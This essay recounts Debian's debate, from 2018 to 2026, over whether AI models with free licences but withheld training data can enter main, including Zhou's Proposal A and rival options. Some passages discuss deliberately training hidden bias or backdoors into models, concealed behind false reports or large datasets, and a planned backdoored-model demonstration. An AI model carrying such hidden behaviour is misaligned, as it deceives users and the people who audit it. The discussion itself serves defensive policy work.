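Zhou replied that they were in no position to enforce an experimental policy before studying more cases, and that they were still undecided about letting ToxicCandy models into main. They also offered to change the name to "SemiFree". Aoki preferred "SanitizedModel", while Hartman liked "toxic candy" because it conveyed that a model was appealing but problematic. Zhou kept the name and added the whitelist to version 0.2 to protect input methods. In April 2025 Aoki wrote that the whitelist had addressed the concern about Japanese input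 by treating it as something other than an AI model.

The whitelist exempted Mozc but did not address Aoki's argument. Zhou replied to it in 2022, writing that people can study a painting or a song and learn from it, but can learn little from a model without its training data. This answers the comparison with photographs well, but it works less well for the dictionary, which people can read and extend without the original texts.

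Debian's reviewers have not adopted ML-Policy's test. They accepted a new version of Mozc into main in autumn 2026, and the problems they listed in Debian's *mozc 3.33.6133+ds1-0.1* (2026) concerned copyright notices and packaging, not training data. Paul Wise pointed out in January 2022 that main already contained ToxicCandy models, such as one for RNNoise, a noise-reduction program whose developers had trained it on proprietary recordings. RNNoise has since come closer to the policy. When Debian accepted it as a separate package in July 2026, its maintainer included the training scripts and stated in Debian's *rnnoise 0.2+ds-1* (2026) that the new model used only publicly available datasets. This may still not satisfy ML-Policy, because publicly available data is not always free.

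Developers of Guix, another free operating system, looked at ML-Policy in 2023 when they needed rules of their own. Simon Tournier saw no difference between trained weights and icons or sounds, and thought weights should be judged by their licence. He thought the ability to recompute them should be recommended but not required. He noted that GNU Backgammon had long distributed a neural network that nobody could retrain from the published files.

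### From hardware to data

In *Deep Learning & Debian Development*, a page last updated on 9 October 2019, Zhou called training data "a half of the source code" of a neural network, with training code as the other half. Zhou found it ironic that publishers who withhold their data can avoid trouble with the GPL by choosing a permissive licence, which leaves users with no right to ask for the data. Zhou also called general AI "very far away", a judgement that looks much less secure now that AI systems write most of the leading laboratories' code and prove famous open conjectures.

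By January 2022 Zhou expected less of ML-Policy. In *Rethink about who we (Debian) are in rapid dev cycle*, an essay reviewing their earlier forecasts, they predicted that it would serve as a warning rather than as practical guidance, and called the definition of ToxicCandy its most valuable part. Their example was Howdy, a face-recognition login program for Linux. Its models were in the public domain, but without training data they were ToxicCandy. Zhou thought that Debian might have to "step aside from the world of AI applications" to stay true to software freedom. They had also given up on persuading Debian to buy GPUs, because the non-free drivers would undermine Debian's claim to be a completely free system. Zhou thought users who needed such software could manage on their own, perhaps with locally built packages of the kind Zhou had proposed in DUPR.

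Later that year the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, interviewed Zhou. In *Episode 5*, Zhou said that a free AI application needs its data, its training code and the code that runs the model, and that "none of them can be missing". If a face recognition model does badly on Asian faces because its training data had too few of them, a developer would need the original dataset to add more and retrain the model. Zhou still called Debian's inability to retrain models on its own machines "a real problem". Their ideal was an application whose data they could download and whose network they could study, reproduce and modify, but they did not expect this in the foreseeable future.

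In October 2024 the OSI was about to publish its Open Source AI Definition, which required developers to provide information about their training data but not the data itself. Zhou refused to endorse it, and in a message of 20 October called it a "historical mistake" that would protect monopolies behind a "data barrier". Six days later, Zhou set out the argument in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024). If an "open source" model started inserting advertisements into its answers, Zhou argued, only the original developer could find the cause and fix it, whereas with ordinary free software someone would delete the offending code and recompile. "No data, no trust," they wrote, and asked whether Debian needed a general resolution.

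Zhou said in that message that their views had mostly stayed the same over six years, but their emphasis had changed considerably. In 2018 they had doubted that a model could be free if people needed Nvidia's software to retrain it, even if its publisher had released everything. By 2024 they were discussing only what publishers withheld. The later argument is easier to turn into a rule, because a publisher can comply with it. It is also likely to stay relevant longer, since free GPU software such as ROCm can gradually remove the need for Nvidia's software, while users cannot recreate data they have never seen.

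Hartman, who had defended the name "toxic candy" in 2019, came to think that such models were less harmful than they had seemed. In *A Different Take on AI* (2025), Hartman argued that the weights are often the preferred form for making a new model, and that insisting on data would help large companies and drive small contributors out of free software. Zhou's 2018 message partly supports the point about weights, since Zhou wrote that modifying a network usually means fine-tuning, which needs the weights but not the original data. Fine-tuning might well stop the advertisements in Zhou's example, but it would not show why the model had learned to produce them or whether it might do so again.

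## The 2025 general resolution on AI models

On 2 February 2025, Zhou asked other developers to comment on a draft resolution in *need your help on the AI-DFSG general resolution prepration* (2025). The draft had two proposals on ToxicCandy models, which have a free licence but missing or non-free training data. Proposal A would not count these models as free software, and Proposal B would. Zhou asked whether a proposal had to be neutral, since their text showed "a clear tendency". They also asked what practical outcome a vote would have, and the resolution was later stopped over this question.

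### What Proposal A would have barred

Zhou posted the formal proposal on 19 April. It contained only Proposal A, and Zhou invited anyone who disagreed to write a competing option. It was Zhou's first general resolution. Debian lists eight sponsors, three more than required, and gives 21 April as the start of the discussion period.

Timo Röhling, one of the eight, quoted the full text when sponsoring it. The proposal applied to a model with a free licence if at least one of two things was true:

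- The training data or simulator was private, proprietary or inaccessible to the public.
- The publisher did not provide the original training program.

Such a model would not comply with the DFSG, so it could not go into main or contrib, which both require compliance. The proposal expressly left open whether the model could go into non-free, though Zhou had written in February that non-free was suitable. The proposal did not cover the programs that train or run models, so PyTorch was not at risk.

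Zhou originally wrote "open source license". Hartman objected on 5 May that Debian judges licences by the DFSG, not by the OSI's definition of open source, and Zhou changed the phrase to "DFSG-compatible license" in *Proposal A Amendament* (2025). Zhou, writing as lumin (2025), had explained in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* that they avoided such wording because it seemed paradoxical to say that something under a DFSG-compliant licence did not comply with the DFSG. Other readers saw no paradox, since a program can have a free licence and still fail the DFSG because its source code is missing.

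### Zhou's five rationales

Appendix A, which Debian published with the proposal, gives five reasons for excluding these models.

The first is that people cannot modify them freely enough. Users can fine-tune a large language model (LLM) without its original data, often by a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction BA, so that the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096) together have 65,536. Zhou argued that fine-tuning was too narrow to be the only preferred form of modification. Someone might want to support a new language by changing the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. They might also want to extend how much text the model can handle at once, or redesign the network.

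Some of these examples are weak, because developers have added vocabulary to published language models, and increased the amount of text they can handle, by training them further on new data. Redesigning the network is a better example, because the old weights may not fit the new design. Christian Kastner, another of the eight sponsors, had admitted in February to a "slight doubt" about the argument, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had built something useful from Meta's Llama model without having Llama's training data. He still thought that a derived model could not make up for a base model that was not free, because nobody could reproduce the derived model if the base model disappeared.

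Zhou's second rationale compares training with compiling. The compiler gcc turns the file emacs.c into the text editor Emacs, and developers change Emacs by editing that file. Training software turns training data into a model, so on this view the data is the model's source code. Russ Allbery, a former maintainer of Debian's GNU Backgammon package, called this the simplest and most consistent position but doubted that it was practical. Retraining could take more computing power than Debian wanted to use, and random steps in training might make it impossible to reproduce the same weights. Upstream developers might also have thrown the data away. People also rarely fix a bug by changing the data and retraining. Allbery had often patched the backgammon program's ordinary source code but had never thought of changing its training data.

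High computing costs and lost data would make Zhou's rule hard to apply, but they don't make the analogy wrong. Allbery's experience of maintaining the package is a bigger problem for the analogy, because Debian's usual test is the preferred form of modification. That form probably varies between models. A developer who finds mislabelled photographs in a small image classifier's training set may well correct them and retrain. With a large language model, almost everyone outside the company that made it would start from the weights.

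The third rationale is reproducibility. As in ML-Policy, Zhou did not insist on identical weights, but argued that someone who collects different data and writes new code from the publisher's description has made a new model, not reproduced the old one. Aigars Mahinovs (2025) took the opposite view in *Draft*, proposing that Debian treat a complete description of the data as the source code and the data itself as an intermediate product. People with enough resources could then build an updated model, and Debian would not have to distribute the data. If retraining was too expensive, the publisher would have to provide a way to modify the model directly. Mahinovs took the idea of "data information" from the OSI's Open Source AI Definition, which Zhou had refused to endorse.

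A description may be dishonest, however, which matters for Zhou's fourth rationale, on security and bias. Zhou argued that only the original author can fix a harmful model at its root, so everyone else has to replace the model or accept a change to the weights that they cannot understand. Kastner imagined deliberately training a hidden bias into a model, then publishing the code and a false technical report but withholding the data. Nobody could easily show that the report was false. But Allbery pointed out that having the data gives only partial protection, because Debian would have to retrain the model and ship its own copy, and an attacker might have hidden a backdoor in a dataset too large for anyone to inspect.

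The fifth rationale is the freedom to study. Without the training data, users cannot tell whether a model learned from GPL-licensed code, or whether it copies that code into its output without the licence. A publisher can delete copyrighted material from a dataset but cannot easily remove the material's influence from the weights. Hartman answered in *A Different Take on AI* that Debian has always cared less about transparency than about being able to use, share and modify software, and that the DFSG does not require transparency.

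### The costs Zhou conceded

Debian published Zhou's own account of the drawbacks in Appendix D. Almost no useful existing model could enter main, so Debian could not ship most AI software without relying on downloads. People might also criticise Debian as too conservative. Zhou saw a "temporary paradox": early free software developers could write a program such as Emacs themselves and then call it free, but volunteers cannot easily train a large model, so they would be defining a kind of free software that they could not yet make.

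Zhou thought the downloads would not bother users, because people already get most models that way. This argument is less convincing for people who install Debian on machines without internet access. The proposal would also have spared Debian, at least for a while, from handling packages of more than 10 GB and sending them to thousands of mirrors.

### Hartman's alternative

In *A Different Take on AI*, Hartman used DeepSeekMath, a mathematical language model, to show how a data requirement would favour large companies. Anyone who wanted all its training data would need the huge web archive Common Crawl, the scripts that selected mathematical pages from it, and the data behind the earlier model that DeepSeek started from. Hartman argued that only well-funded organisations could use all this, and that a smaller developer who wanted to change a model's bias would retrain the existing weights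 anyway. Publishers might also have to withdraw data for copyright reasons, which could suddenly make a free model non-free.

Zhou replied that Hartman's approach protected the freedom to make derived works but not the freedom to study, reproduce and modify the base model. Zhou also did not see how Proposal A would harm anyone, because Debian could still put models in non-free, and programs in main could download them. Zhou's package DebGPT, which connects to language models, already worked either through an outside service or by downloading a model.

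This answers the worry about users better than the worry about small developers. A developer who fine-tunes a published model and releases all their own data and code would still be excluded from main because of what another company had withheld. But that developer would not lose many users. Kastner noted that people already download models from sites such as Hugging Face, and thought the decision mattered mostly to Debian.

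In May, Hartman's *Proposal Alternative* (2025) turned the objection into a ballot option. Under that option, software containing a model could enter main if users had a practical way to modify the model. Providing the original training data would satisfy this. Providing a base model and all the data used to fine-tune it could too, especially if users could swap in another base model. A model with tools for further training might also qualify, if the upstream project itself worked that way. Upstream could not withhold a form better suited to modification, so the weights alone would not qualify if a company routinely retrained its model on private data.

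Hartman compared fine-tuning to programming in Smalltalk, where developers change a running system and save the result instead of rebuilding it from source files. Hartman added that LoRA corrections resemble the patch files that the DFSG already allow. These comparisons fit language models better than Zhou's compiler analogy does, but they do not address Kastner's concern about a bias that the publisher has hidden.

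### Glaser's counter-proposal

Thorsten Glaser's *Counter-Proposal* (2025) set stricter rules. It would have required all the training data for a model in main to be available, open to inspection and under free licences, and the training software to be in main. Debian would have had to train the model while building the package or be able to rebuild one that was effectively identical. The proposal would have barred models trained on illegally obtained works even from non-free, a section Zhou had left out of Proposal A.

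The counter-proposal also covered anything people made with generative AI. Glaser considered a model's output to be derived from its training data and no freer than the model itself, so code written with help from a non-free model could not enter main. The commenter geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, objected that this would require every upstream project to refuse such help, and that Debian would be interpreting copyright more strictly than the courts probably would. Glaser, writing as mirabilos (2025) in the same source, explained that models trained on non-free data could go only into non-free because a model is a lossy compression of its training data.

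When Glaser resubmitted the text in February 2026, another participant replied that the clause on AI output would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, the compiler project LLVM and everything that depends on them, which is most of Debian.

### Public data outside the archive

Proposal A was clear about secret data but not about data that anyone could download from a site outside Debian. Ian Jackson supported the proposal and understood it to require both the data and the training program to be in main. Gerardo (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about the February draft, reasoning that if the dataset was part of the source, Debian would have to host it. This surprised geofft, given how large some datasets are. Zhou's ML-Policy had allowed the data to be hosted outside Debian.

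Data can also be public without being free. The developers of the bird-identification program might, for example, release their photographs for academic use only. ML-Policy classes a model trained on them as ToxicCandy. Under Proposal A, the model's status depends on whether "proprietary" includes photographs with a restrictive licence. If it does not, the model falls outside the proposal and could perhaps enter main. That would have made the proposal weaker than the policy it grew out of. On Jackson's reading, the photographs would have to be in main, so the model would not qualify.

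geofft raised a similar question about training programs that need Nvidia's CUDA. The publisher may have released the whole program, but Debian could not put it in main. The proposal did not settle whether a model trained this way could still go there, although Zhou had started from almost the same question in 2018.

### GNU Backgammon

Simon McVittie asked how many packages already in main the proposal would affect, and whether developers would have to remove them immediately. Debian was then in a freeze, the period before a stable release when developers mostly fix bugs.

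Allbery named one of them, GNU Backgammon (gnubg), which uses a neural network to play against people and has been in Debian since 2001. Allbery had not thought much about the network's weights while maintaining the package, and suspected that their source might no longer exist.

Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist and Debian developer, had already looked for it. The training program was apparently available under the GPL. The data was apparently available too, but without a licence. Zacchiroli and Allbery both thought that records of backgammon games were probably not copyrightable, but Zacchiroli did not know how Debian could accept them on that basis while rejecting other unlicensed material. Finding the files had meant asking on the gnubg mailing list, and some links came only by private email. Zacchiroli could not get the training to run, partly because it was all written in Python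 2, an obsolete version of the language. He thought gnubg might be able to stay in main with significant work.

Taken literally, Proposal A might not have affected gnubg, as long as its developers made both sets of files easy to find. On Jackson's reading, someone would have had to package them and settle the status of the game records. This was an unusually easy case because the model was small, the developers cooperated and the data probably had no owner. Even so, the attempt to retrain the model required private correspondence, and it failed.

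Allbery concluded in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) that main already contained plenty of models trained on non-free data. Debian had been accepting them without much thought, so passing Proposal A would change its practice, even if it brought that practice closer to its principles. Allbery wanted a list of affected packages and a plan for them, and saw nothing wrong with withdrawing the proposal until those existed.

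### Withdrawal and unfinished work

On 5 May Zhou still leaned towards going ahead with Proposal A, which they considered mature, and pointed out that the discussion had begun seven years earlier. Jeremy Bícha urged them to withdraw the proposal and resubmit it later, since the discussion period could be extended only until 12 May and nobody knew which packages would be affected.

Three days later, Zhou (2025), in *withdrawing Proposal A*, wrote that Debian was not ready to vote, because supporters of other views had had too little time to write their own options and a result without real alternatives would convince fewer people. Zhou had wanted to settle a question of principle, but developers did not know how to vote without knowing the consequences. At first, Zhou made the withdrawal conditional, so that Proposal A would stay on the ballot if another option found enough sponsors. One reply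 pointed out that Debian's constitution did not seem to allow this. The condition stopped mattering when Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, withdrew the alternative the same day. That option had not attracted enough sponsors.

Zhou promised to do two things before trying again. One was to scan every source package in Debian. A program would flag files in formats that often hold weights, such as .safetensors and .npy, as well as unknown binary files and files such as .json or .xml that contained more than 1,000 numbers. People would then check each flagged file. The scan would have given Allbery the beginnings of a list, but the rules as sketched could miss weights stored in C source code, a common way to build a small model into a program.

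The other was a demonstration of a backdoored model, trained on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer, using only software and data already in main. Zhou would then ask people to repair the model by modifying its matrices, since some developers regarded these as the preferred form of modification. Hartman would presumably have tried further training instead of editing the numbers, so a fair test would have to allow that too. It would also have to show that someone with the training data could find and remove the backdoor, which Allbery had doubted.

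Zhou estimated the work might take "a couple of months" and told Allbery there was "not a single trace of 'giving up'" in their mind. More than a year and a half later, Zhou does not appear to have published either the scan or the demonstration, and nobody seems to have revived the proposal.

The question was still open in November 2025, when Pappacoda (2025), one of the eight sponsors, gave a talk about it titled *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*. Pappacoda said that LLMs were too large for Debian to retrain, but that many models were not LLMs. The dataset for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was 40 GB, while Debian's largest package was 1 GB. TinyStories, a dataset for training very small language models, was only about 2 GB. Pappacoda suggested that Debian focus on distributing models that fit its values.

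### The 2026 resolution on AI-assisted contributions

In August 2026, Debian voted on a different AI question, whether its contributors could use AI in their work. The ballot had eight options, from a ban on LLM contributions to various forms of acceptance. Debian compares options in pairs, and an option wins outright if it beats each of the others. The winner was Option 5, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", proposed by Marc Haber. According to Debian, it beat its closest rival, which would have allowed AI-assisted contributions under stricter conditions, by 203 votes to 148. It beat "None of the above" by 281 to 126.

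Under the winning text, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Contributors are responsible for whatever they submit and must understand and review it. Debian encourages but does not require them to disclose their use of AI.

Zhou is not among the listed proposers or seconders of any option. Among the sponsors of Proposal A, Kastner, Röhling and Matthias Urlichs seconded the winning option, while Pappacoda seconded one that asked contributors to avoid LLMs altogether. Developers who wanted strict rules for models in main evidently did not all agree about using them.

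The resolution concerns how people produce their contributions, so it does not decide which models may enter main. It leaves Debian's existing policies on licensing and software freedom in force, and these do not define the source code of a trained model. A developer may now use an LLM to package the bird-identification program, but the FTP masters still have to decide for themselves whether the program's weights can go into main.
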